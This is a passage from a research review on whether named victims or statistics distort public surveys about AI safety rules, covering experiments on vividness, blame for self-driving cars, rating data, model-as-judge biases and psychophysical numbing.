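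Vivid detail probably has a small effect on attitudes on average, but the effect can go in either direction, and most of the evidence comes from advertisements and health messages. It is even harder to rule out that stories change attitudes by adding information. Stories clearly change attitudes when the alternative is no relevant message, but the few experiments that gave both groups the same information cannot show whether the story adds anything. People may have learned from the photograph of Kurdi that small children were making the crossing. The photograph evidently did not persuade them that immigration would do Portugal less harm, so anything they learned was more likely about the danger to refugees than about the consequences of admitting them.

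## Whether named victims sway judgements of AI

When people judge an AI system, they react to the machine as well as to the victim. Respondents who want a stricter chatbot after reading about Daniel may be reacting to Daniel, or they may hold chatbots to a high standard regardless of who is hurt. Few studies can separate these reactions. Two experiments compared personal stories of harm from AI with statistics, but they measured how worried people were and how safe they thought a technology was, not what rule they thought an AI system should follow.

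### Stories about harm from AI

In the larger experiment, Tabi Ward and her colleagues wrote pairs of short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the size of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Both kinds of story raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more.

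Concern was slightly lower, by 0.06 points, after the statistical stories than after the individual ones (p = 0.016). With that many people in two equal groups, this p-value implies a d of about 0.11, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial concern. Lee and Feeley's average for gifts of money and time was almost the same, at 0.10.

Ward and her colleagues think the individual stories worked because they were more vivid. Differences in how vivid people found the stories statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in concern, while differences in how controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none. They conclude that vividness explains the whole effect because the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. That goes too far, because the margin of error around the remaining gap is wide enough to include one as large as the original. People also rated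 the stories' vividness themselves, and those who were worried by a story for some other reason may have called it vivid too.

A figure caption in the team's own summary describes the individual stories as less vivid, which contradicts this account, but the caption is probably a mistake. The analysis coded individual stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2, and the effect through vividness was negative. If the statistical stories had been more vivid, a negative effect would mean that vividness made people less concerned, which is the opposite of what the researchers conclude.

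Like the comparison between Rokia and the statistics about hunger, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of identifying a victim. Readers may also have become more concerned because they thought such harm more likely, not because their values had changed. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one that described an imaginary future instead of coming from a news report. A company that invents its cases could therefore worry people more with an event that has never happened than with real ones.

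The other experiment is easy to misread as a test of identification. In *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, Wong (2019) asked 600 drivers from Britain and Hong Kong to read a fictional news report about a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. One version focused on the victim and the other on facts and statistics. The drivers then rated the safety of self-driving cars on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.72 among those who read about the victim and 2.90 among those who read the statistics (p = 0.021, d of about 0.2).

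Both reports name the pedestrian, Jordan Brown, so both groups read about an identified victim. One report adds that she was wearing a suit, was on her way to a job interview and had apparently run into the road after a document. The other instead describes the car's 3D mapping, radar and laser sensors. It also says that self-driving cars had cut road accidents by 22% in six years and prevented an estimated 55,299 deaths, and that this was only the second such accident of the year.

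Anyone who believed those figures had a good reason to think the cars safer. The account of Brown ends with a sentence about fewer accidents but gives no numbers. The statistics could therefore explain the whole gap between the groups, even if Brown's suit and interview had no effect. Wong attributes the gap to a difference between emotional and logical reasoning, but the study did not measure how people reasoned. The figures' small effect is perhaps more surprising. Both groups' averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so even readers who had learned about tens of thousands of lives saved leaned towards thinking the cars unsafe.

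No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have improved on these early studies by changing only whether the victim of an AI harm is identified. Newer research has mostly compared kinds of harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about harm to jobs and children were better at moving them to act than messages about the risk of extinction.

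These results are not clear evidence of an identifiable victim effect. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can point to the victims of one, but a message about "children" or "workers" need not identify anyone either, because these are categories of people. The results may also arise because people think that immediate harms are more likely, or that they can do more about them.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) is about local decision-making rather than AI, but its setting is closer to an organisation's public consultation. In an experiment, participants read AI-written summaries of other people's views on a civic issue. Summaries that emphasised people's experiences increased respect and trust by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with summaries that consisted mainly of opinions, but did not change readers'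 positions on the issue. If this also holds for AI, panel members who hear from Daniel's family might listen to one another more sympathetically and still vote the same way. However, both kinds of summary described other people's views, so the study did not compare a story with a statistic.

### Blame for the same mistake

People often blame a machine more than a person for the same act, whoever the victim is. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents, each with three endings (a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries). Half the participants learned that a computer was driving and half that a person was. The incidents were otherwise identical. In five of the six, participants blamed the computer more than the human driver and trusted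 it less.

The sixth incident, which involved a bus, sharply reversed the pattern, and a second experiment suggested why. People blamed the human driver more when there were clear signs that something was about to happen, apparently because they expect people to be better than machines at reading such signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people ask whether this kind of driver should have been able to avoid this kind of accident, rather than applying a single, higher standard to machines. People's ideas about what machines can do may be wrong.

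Studies of crashes in cars that share control with a driver have similar results. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, researchers led by Peng Liu found that people assigned more blame, and thought the victim should receive more compensation, when the automated system had caused the crash than when the driver had. The victim's loss was no greater, so the extra compensation must reflect how people feel about the cause. The size of the gap is uncertain because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an experiment of this kind by Liu and Du described the system's failure as a "malfunction" and the driver's as "inattentiveness", which may have affected the answers.

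The gap also depends on what the car was trying to do. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, reports three experiments that described cars taking a risk to avoid danger or keep traffic moving, for example by crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. People blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

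These experiments varied the driver and kept the victim the same, so identification cannot explain their results. A survey about Daniel's case could mix the effect of identifying him with the effect of whether a person or a machine advised him. Suppose a nurse on a telephone line had told him that his chest pain sounded like indigestion. Respondents might blame the nurse less than the chatbot, or they might blame the nurse more if they expect a nurse to notice fear in a caller's voice. A company that compared survey answers about Daniel with an older survey about medical staff could easily attribute an effect to his name and age when it came from replacing the nurse with a machine.

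### Demands for very safe machines

People also want machines to be much safer than humans even when they haven't been told about a victim. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked people in South Korea and China how acceptable various rates of death, injury and damage would be. Some judged the rates for ordinary cars and others for self-driving cars. A typical item described one death a year for every 10,000 people.

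For each kind of car, Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of harm that a given share of respondents would accept, and compared the two rates. Half the Koreans would accept ordinary cars that killed 10 people per million each year, but self-driving cars only if they killed no more than about 2.2 per million, a requirement about 4.5 times as strict. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For property damage alone, it was 3.5 in both countries.

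Emotion does not seem to be the main reason. In a later study, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average driver. Those who imagined a self-driving taxi found the risk less acceptable, and their lower trust in the car explained this better than fear and dread did. The question mentioned no victim, so sympathy for one could not have affected their answers.

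In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) suggest another reason, that people overrate their own driving. They asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Only 11% were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and those who thought themselves the safest drivers demanded the most safety from the car. This demand was sensible given their beliefs, since a very safe driver would gain nothing from a car only slightly safer than average, but they had overestimated their own ability.

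Some of the resistance was to the technology itself. At high levels of safety, more people would accept a ride from a human driver than from an equally safe self-driving car. Shariff and colleagues link this to "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does a task at least as well as a person.

People also hold AI systems other than cars to high standards. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Anyone who applies that standard to medical advice will want a very cautious chatbot before hearing about Daniel. A company that asks people only about Daniel can't tell how much of the caution in their answers was there already.

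An observer could easily mistake a strong reaction to an incident for the identifiable victim effect. In their paper on whether AI should break the law, Zhang and colleagues describe a Waymo driverless car that did not follow a police officer's directions as a parade approached in Phoenix in 2023. The car stopped traffic and frustrated the officer and its passengers. If a state barred such cars from its freeways after several incidents like this, even though they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the ban could look like an example of the effect.

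If nobody had been hurt, sympathy for an identified victim couldn't explain the ban, even if a few vivid incidents seemed to have outweighed the statistics. The ban wasn't necessarily a mistake either. An average over millions of miles may be a poor guide to how the cars behave when the police close a road, and cars that run the same software could all repeat the same error. Officials may also care whether a car obeys the police, which injury figures do not measure. If one of the cars had killed a road worker whose name then appeared in every newspaper, the state might have imposed the same ban for the same reasons, and many people would have assumed that the name was the cause.

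### Four ways of collecting public values

Researchers and companies use several formats to find out what the public wants from AI, and an identified victim could affect each differently. No experiment seems to have measured the effect in any of these formats, so the last column of the table is a prediction based on research into donations, attitudes and blame.

| Format | Who is identified | Does the respondent see both sides? | Possible shift |
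|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine dilemmas | Everyone who might die, but without names | Yes | Little from identification, more from details such as age or occupation |
| Ratings of model answers | Often the user, rarely anyone else | Both answers, but not their consequences | Towards what the user needs or wants |
| Votes on general principles | Nobody | Usually not | Little, except after a widely reported harm |
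| Judgements of use cases | Depends on the description | Sometimes | Towards the side that has a story |

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people to choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, such as hit one pedestrian or swerve into five. Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million of these choices in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The victims are unnamed but identified, because each scenario specifies who will die under each choice.

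The victims on both sides are identified, so identification alone favours neither. People also see both groups together. When Kogut and Ritov's students had to choose between one child and seven, they gave more to the group. Participants in the Moral Machine likewise strongly preferred saving more lives, though according to Wong, this preference was weaker in East Asian countries than in Western ones.

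The drawings also distinguish doctors, criminals and homeless people, so respondents may use these details simply because the website provides them. All the deaths are certain, whereas a real car mostly shifts small risks between people. If Frick is right that certain death gives someone a stronger claim than a small risk does, answers to these dilemmas don't show how a car should deal with ordinary traffic. The format avoids one possible distortion by leaving out statistical victims.

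When people rate model answers, by contrast, each rater reads a user's message and two possible replies, then chooses the better one. A company collects many such choices and trains its model to produce the kind of reply that raters prefer. The user is often identified, since people tell chatbots about their age, illness or marriage, but other people whom the reply might affect usually are not.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is desperate to see his daughter and asks how to find out where his former wife has moved. The rater can picture him and his disappointment, but knows nothing about his former wife, who may have moved to escape him. If the identifiable victim effect applies here, it should make raters favour a helpful reply. In a survey about Daniel, the same effect should make respondents favour caution, because the identified person has already suffered from the chatbot's advice.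 The effect could therefore push the public towards either stricter or more permissive AI, depending on who is identified.

Raters also have to imagine the consequences. A rater who sees Daniel's question on the night he asked it does not know that he will die. Someone who imagines a heart attack may prefer a reply that sends him to hospital, while someone who imagines an anxious man with indigestion may prefer one that reassures him. Previous research on vivid descriptions gives little indication of which outcome raters will imagine.

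Another approach is to have people vote on general principles instead of judging individual cases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed statements of what the AI should or should not do, and voted on each other's statements. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that had broad support.

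When people vote on general principles, no victim's name or face can sway them. But they judge each principle separately, so they can agree both that a chatbot should be as helpful as possible and that it should never give dangerous advice. Their votes don't show which principle they would give up in Daniel's case. People may also hold their answers to abstract questions weakly.

A victim in the news could still influence the vote, as Alan Kurdi may have influenced the Portuguese survey on immigration. If a chatbot's bad advice had killed someone just before the vote on its rules, and the case had been widely reported, people might have supported stricter principles. The organisers would have found no sign of this in their questions.

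In judgements of use cases, people say whether AI should do a particular job, such as giving medical advice or deciding who gets a loan. Some researchers describe only the job and identify nobody. Others add a typical user or an example of what could go wrong, and the choice of example may affect people's answers.

Mun and colleagues (2024) tried to balance the question in *Particip-AI* by asking people to consider the effects of both developing and not developing an AI use. But respondents had to think of the harms and benefits themselves. People can probably recall a harm from the news more easily than a patient who stayed healthy because a chatbot reassured them, so the answers may still be lopsided.

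### Language models as judges

It matters whether models themselves favour identified victims, because public values sometimes reach an AI system through another model. After the vote on principles, Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers using those principles, and then trained the chatbot on the results. Each pair responded to a particular prompt, so an identified user in the prompt could affect the comparison, even though no voter had read about one. Companies may also use models to summarise what thousands of people have written.

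Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested this with 16 language models in March and April 2026. The first of ten experiments was a version of the Rokia comparison. The models read either a short biography of a child, with a name and age, or statistics on a food shortage, and then allocated between $0 and $5 of imaginary money. Some prompts asked how much the model would give, and others how much a typical person should give. Across 3,726 trials, the average allocation was $4.06 for the identified victim and $3.79 for the statistical victims (pooled d = 0.22).

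That average hides very large differences between models. The table gives nine of the 16.

| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
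| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

With results this varied, the pooled figure mainly reflects which models Raiyan happened to include. A company that uses one model as a judge can learn very little about that model from the average of 16.

The d values can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 allocated only five cents less to the identified victim, but its answers varied so little that the difference gives a d of −0.30. A d of that size in Lee and Feeley's average would mean a substantial difference between groups of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash always allocated the full $5, so its d of zero may hide a preference that the scale was too short to reveal. Majumder and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with people who offered the whole $5.

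Raiyan suggests that the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant strengthens the effect. The evidence is that d for LLaMA 3 70B was 0.47 before this training and 1.38 after it. A smaller LLaMA model was meant to provide a second comparison, but its trained version always allocated $5 and its untrained version often gave no usable answer. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim, and Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions may differ in other ways.

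When people did arithmetic before reading about Rokia, they gave her less. Raiyan expected asking models to reason step by step to have a similar effect, but it increased the gap between identified and statistical victims from d = 0.15 to d = 0.41. The gap reliably disappeared only when the prompt instructed the model to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare, which more or less told it which answer to give.

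Loewenstein and Small described how people moved by a victim find reasons why that victim deserves help. Step-by-step prompts may have a similar effect by giving a model more room to produce reasons for helping the identified child. However, DeepSeek R1, which its developer trained specifically to reason, allocated more to the statistical victims, so the larger gap with step-by-step prompts does not establish that reasoning in general makes models favour identified victims.

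The models' reported feelings also followed a different pattern from people's. Raiyan asked each model to rate its distress and empathy on a scale designed for humans. These ratings correlated with the amounts allocated more strongly for statistical victims (r = 0.59) than for identified ones (r = 0.35). In people, Small and colleagues had found the strongest correlation among those who read about Rokia, the identified victim. The difference may be an artefact, because several models allocated close to the maximum to the identified victim, which left little variation for the ratings to correlate with.

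Raiyan concludes that the effect is about twice as large in models as in people, but mistakenly treats Lee and Feeley's average for a single identified victim as d = 0.10. That average is r = 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.20, almost the same as the pooled result for models. Other baselines would make the models look more biased. Lee and Feeley's average was close to zero when the unidentified victims were a group, as they were in Raiyan's prompts, and Maier and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the Rokia comparison with imaginary money.

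The paper also misnumbers the experiments by Small and colleagues. It places the arithmetic in Study 2 and the lesson about the effect in Study 3, but the arithmetic was in Study 4 and the comparison with and without a lesson was in Study 1. This doesn't affect the results for models, but anyone comparing them with the human experiments should check the original studies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests. It is hard to guess how the newer models would behave, because the 16 tested differed from one another and even models from the same developer could show opposite effects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had one of the largest effects in the study, and its GPT-5.2 had the largest reversal.

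A more basic limitation is that dividing imaginary money is a different task from judging an answer or summarising opinions. A model that gives an extra dollar to a named child might still apply a written principle consistently. But if the preference did carry over, it would affect every judgement the model made, whereas human raters' differing reactions would partly cancel out. Suppose a company asked Kimi K2.5 to summarise thousands of comments about medical chatbots, a few of which described a relative's death. The model might give those few too much weight, and the company could then mistake the model's preference for the public's.

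Language models could also help to detect this problem. The *BAIT* benchmark (2026) tests whether they can spot passages in news stories that are likely to bias readers. It counts a passage as an example of the identifiable victim effect if it relies on one person's story and leaves out or plays down the statistics, but not if it presents the story alongside statistical context. By this definition, a model should flag a survey that included only Daniel's story, but not one that also gave the chatbot's error rate.

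Some evidence supports this definition, since donors gave less to Rokia when the letter also included statistics. But respondents may remember Daniel long after they forget the rate. *BAIT* also assumes that a named victim has a far stronger effect than statistics, which the larger replications with human donors do not support. A model that learned this definition could identify surveys that use a story one-sidedly, but a company could not use it to find out whether the story had changed anyone's answer.

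## Whether statistics give a truer picture of people's values

Calling Daniel's case distorting implies that another question would reveal respondents' values more accurately. The obvious alternative is to ask what error rate is acceptable, without describing a patient. But people also have trouble with numbers of deaths, and the evidence for this is in some respects better than the evidence about vivid cases.

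### The same lives in a larger crisis

*Psychophysical numbing* is the declining weight people give to each additional life as the number at risk grows. The name comes from research on the senses. A candle brightens a dark room but makes no noticeable difference in a sunlit one. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people value saving lives in a similar way.

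In Study 1, 54 students imagined that they governed a small country and compared pairs of programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with plans for jobs and roads at home, but never with each other. On a scale from −6 to 6, they rated the small-camp programme at 0.45 and the large-camp programme at −0.20. Nearly all agreed afterwards that both would save the same number of people. Even so, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger one, and 42% had no preference.

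A person could sensibly prefer the smaller camp because scarce water might start a riot in a large one, or because the people it saved might catch cholera again. However, only one student mentioned riots, and several of the seven who mentioned reinfection used it to argue for the larger camp.

Study 2 asked 162 students about a plane whose equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet another 45% of a small camp's need for water, or another 2% of a large camp's. The analysis left out students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp. The rest rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% of the time for large ones.

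Participants also rated a plane whose equipment had only a 60% chance of working. This lowers the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size changed the ratings by nearly two points, even though it didn't affect the number of lives saved.

The wording may explain part of this. The question was about the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp", and meeting 45% of a camp's need is a larger benefit to that camp than meeting 2%. Some students may have taken the question to be about the share of need met, and answered it correctly. The decisions about whether to send the plane are harder to explain this way.

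In Study 3, 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Of these students, 65% required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. The table gives this group's median answers and the price per life they imply.

| Deaths last year | Lives the treatment must save | Share of deaths | Implied price per life |
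|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | $1,111 |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% | $167 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | $100 |

Another 28% required the same number of lives regardless of the disease. Their median answer was 100 lives, or $100,000 a life, a thousand times the lowest price in the table. A company that asked for an acceptable error rate could get equally scattered answers, and their average would mean little.

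The students then ranked three treatments with all the figures side by side. More than 60% now ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% by the proportion.

### The shape of the curve

If people counted every death equally, a graph of how bad they judge deaths to be against the number of deaths would be a straight line. Psychophysical numbing produces a *concave* curve, which rises steeply at first and then keeps rising but more and more slowly. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues took this shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty.

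Suppose the badness of a disaster is the square root of the number of deaths. One death then has a badness of 1, and a hundred deaths have a badness of only 10. A programme that cuts deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces badness from 44.7 to 31.6, a gain of 13.1. A programme that cuts deaths from 99,000 to 98,000 reduces it from 314.6 to 313.0, a gain of 1.6. Both save 1,000 people, but the first seems about eight times as valuable.

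The curve also makes one person count for less when more people are at risk. *Compassion Fade* (2014) asks readers to imagine a woman whose life they could save with a donation, and then to imagine that 87 other people are also at risk. On the square-root curve, saving her is worth 1 when she is alone and √88 − √87, or about 0.05, when she is one of 88. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) treats this pattern as evidence of "profound incoherence", because people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one in danger but neglect the same life in a larger tragedy.

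Real curves can be flatter still. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study by Summers and colleagues of how large people thought the death tolls of wars were. Perceived size grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, whereas a square root is a power of 0.5. A war with nine times the deaths would therefore seem about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, which would fit a square root.)

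When the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the power rose to 0.99, so the curve was almost a straight line. This is evidence against the idea that the curve measures how much people value lives, since people's values don't depend on whether deaths are counted per day or per war.

An article from the British Academy traces the curve to the death tolls people usually encounter. Most fatal events kill few people, so we often compare small tolls and rarely compare large ones. The article predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country like Britain, which is not used to mass deaths. If so, two groups of people could care equally about human life and still give different answers about an error rate because they had followed different news.

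### What replicated

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Study 2 replicated twice. The partial η² for camp size, which is the share of variation it accounts for once other effects are set aside, was 0.55 in the original study, and 0.62 and 0.24 in the replications.

Study 1 failed to replicate in three attempts, and the effect reversed each time. People preferred to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp, where they were a smaller proportion of the total. These reversals were not marginal, with a partial η² of 0.06 to 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the original effect. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including how people compared the programmes, what they knew, and whether they gave priority to their own country.

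The studies also differed in how they described the benefits. Study 1 gave the number of lives each programme would save. Study 2 gave the percentage of the camp's need that the plane would meet in each scenario, and mentioned the number of lives only in the introduction. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the conflicting results. If it does, survey questions about an acceptable error rate are the kind most likely to produce numbing, because a rate is a proportion.

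Gilad Feldman worked on these replications and on the failed replications of the Rokia experiment and Kogut and Ritov's experiment. His teams' methods can therefore confirm a classic effect, which makes their null results for identified victims a little more credible.

### When more victims bring less help

On a concave curve, saving a second victim still adds value. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that people help less as the number of victims rises. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on how people feel about victims they cannot help, describes one life plus one life as worth less than two with numbing, and possibly less than one with compassion fade. In an experiment cited in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, people gave less to Rokia and a second child, Moussa, together than to Rokia alone.

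*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. People intended to give less help, and actually gave less, when there were more victims. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) reports an effect of r = −0.11 for the two outcomes together. This is a d of about −0.22, which means that a person who reads about a smaller group will be more generous than a person who reads about a larger one about 56% of the time.

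Saeri and colleagues compared reviews of many fundraising methods and count emphasising individual beneficiaries among the methods with the most robust support. But the only review they list for this method is Butts and colleagues' review of compassion fade. Lee and Feeley's average effect shrank almost to nothing when Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias, which could also have inflated the average for compassion fade.

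The reasons for the effect make it less worrying for surveys. Larger groups reduced how much difference people thought their help would make (r = −0.21) and, less strongly, how good they expected to feel about helping (r = −0.12), but did not significantly reduce empathy. Five dollars may well seem futile against a famine, but a respondent choosing a rule for a chatbot doesn't face that problem, because a rule that prevents a hundred deaths prevents all of them. The effect was also weaker for problems that were certain and severe, such as famine, than for minor ones, such as a lack of schoolbooks.

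Compassion fade also appears in judgments about compensation and punishment, not just in gifts. In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, people judged a dentist who had behaved unethically and harmed a patient. They thought the patient deserved less compensation if he had harmed other patients too. They were also less willing to support sanctions when he had harmed three or ten people than when he had harmed one. Their reported emotions did not differ significantly, so numbed feelings may not be the cause. A company might ask similar questions about blame, and the study suggests that people could make milder demands of a chatbot that harmed a hundred people than of one that harmed only Daniel. The pattern may depend on seeing one case at a time, since Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that larger groups did better on the fundraising site GoFundMe, where donors browse many appeals at once.

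### Birds in oil ponds

Economists met a related problem when they tried to put a price on environmental damage. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay for nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating birds land and drown. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. They offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

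Scope insensitivity means that stated values barely change when the size of the harm or benefit changes. One common explanation is that people asked about saving birds from oil picture a single oil-soaked bird and put a price on the feeling. If so, the number in the question has little effect on their answer, and a statistical question can still lead people to respond to one vivid case. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2014) treats the problem as a limit on using intuition to value human lives in public policy.

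Defenders of such surveys, including the economists Michael Hanemann and Richard Carson, replied that the bird study was a poor test. Its questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so respondents could reasonably have concluded that all three losses were tiny. When Carson reviewed the literature in 1997, he found that most surveys designed to test for sensitivity to scope showed it, particularly those with clear descriptions of the choice and careful interviews.

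This is a good answer to the claim that people ignore numbers, but a weaker answer to the claim that they give them too little weight. A survey passes the usual test if people offer significantly more money for the larger benefit, even if they offer only 20% more for ten times as much. A small increase can be rational when the benefit is saving birds, because people have limited budgets and may care more about keeping a species common than about each bird. Neither reason applies well to someone setting an error rate for a chatbot, because that person pays nothing and is deciding about people.

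### Stated concern for effectiveness

Statistical questions might still be useful if people who endorse getting the most good from each dollar also acted on that principle. *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) pooled 416 results from 124 papers with 74,797 participants. People's answers to questions about effectiveness correlated fairly strongly with giving (r = 0.42), but changing how effective a donation was hardly affected giving (r = 0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.17).

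People who already like a charity may both give to it and call it effective, so the first figure does not show that effectiveness causes generosity. The second figure comes from experiments, so it is better evidence about causes, though its interval is compatible with a modest effect. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists but "give like empathic ones". Their conclusion about empathy is less certain, because in the experiments with photographs and parents' letters, people felt more but were not willing to give more.

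The gap between the two figures gives a company reason to be cautious about general questions. Most respondents might agree that a chatbot should minimise total harm, then hardly change their answers when a rule prevents ten times as much harm. Their agreement could still be sincere, because people can hold a standard on reflection and fail to apply it, and under the definition of distortion the standard is what counts. But the company could not infer from the agreement alone that respondents had weighed any numbers.

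### Charts about a famine

*Evaluating Affective Objectives* tested whether charts numb people. In the experiment, 460 people each watched one of three videos about drought and hunger in Somalia. Each video lasted about five and a half minutes. One used photographs to tell the stories of individuals, one presented charts and statistics, and one mixed the two. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. They gave an average of $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the mixture.

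Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant (d of roughly 0.35), so the experiment did not establish that charts raise less money than stories. It also does not show that adding statistics to a story reduces gifts. The mixed video contained half as much material about individuals, so its low figure could come from the added charts or from the missing stories. Donors also gave less when statistics accompanied Rokia's story, but in that experiment the story stayed in the letter.

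The videos had little effect on what people said they felt. None of the five feelings measured differed significantly across the three groups as a whole, although viewers of the stories were slightly more upset than viewers of the charts. Ratings of how important the situation was, which are closer to a stated value, rose from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 5 across all viewers after the video. Some of that rise may come from answering the same question twice, since no group answered twice without watching a video.

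### Answers without opinions

Numbing and scope insensitivity concern people who have a view but respond weakly to quantities, while some respondents have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers often had little relation to one another. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers can change sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

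General principles are likely to attract non-attitudes, because people can endorse a principle they have never considered and don't have to give anything up until a case forces a choice.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the human ratings that companies use to train language models. It distinguishes a non-attitude from a *constructed preference*, which a person assembles on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference carries some information about what the person cares about, but another wording might produce a different one. The paper also distinguishes non-attitudes and constructed preferences from mistakes in the rating task and from genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

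Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two collections of ratings. In one of them, PRISM, some people had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

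In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The requests are similarly dangerous, but the second could sound like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. The rater may have had a view about sabotage but misunderstood the second prompt.

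People who rated more consistently also gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers make the public look more permissive than it is. The pattern could also arise because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency may therefore remove people with moderate views along with people who have no views.

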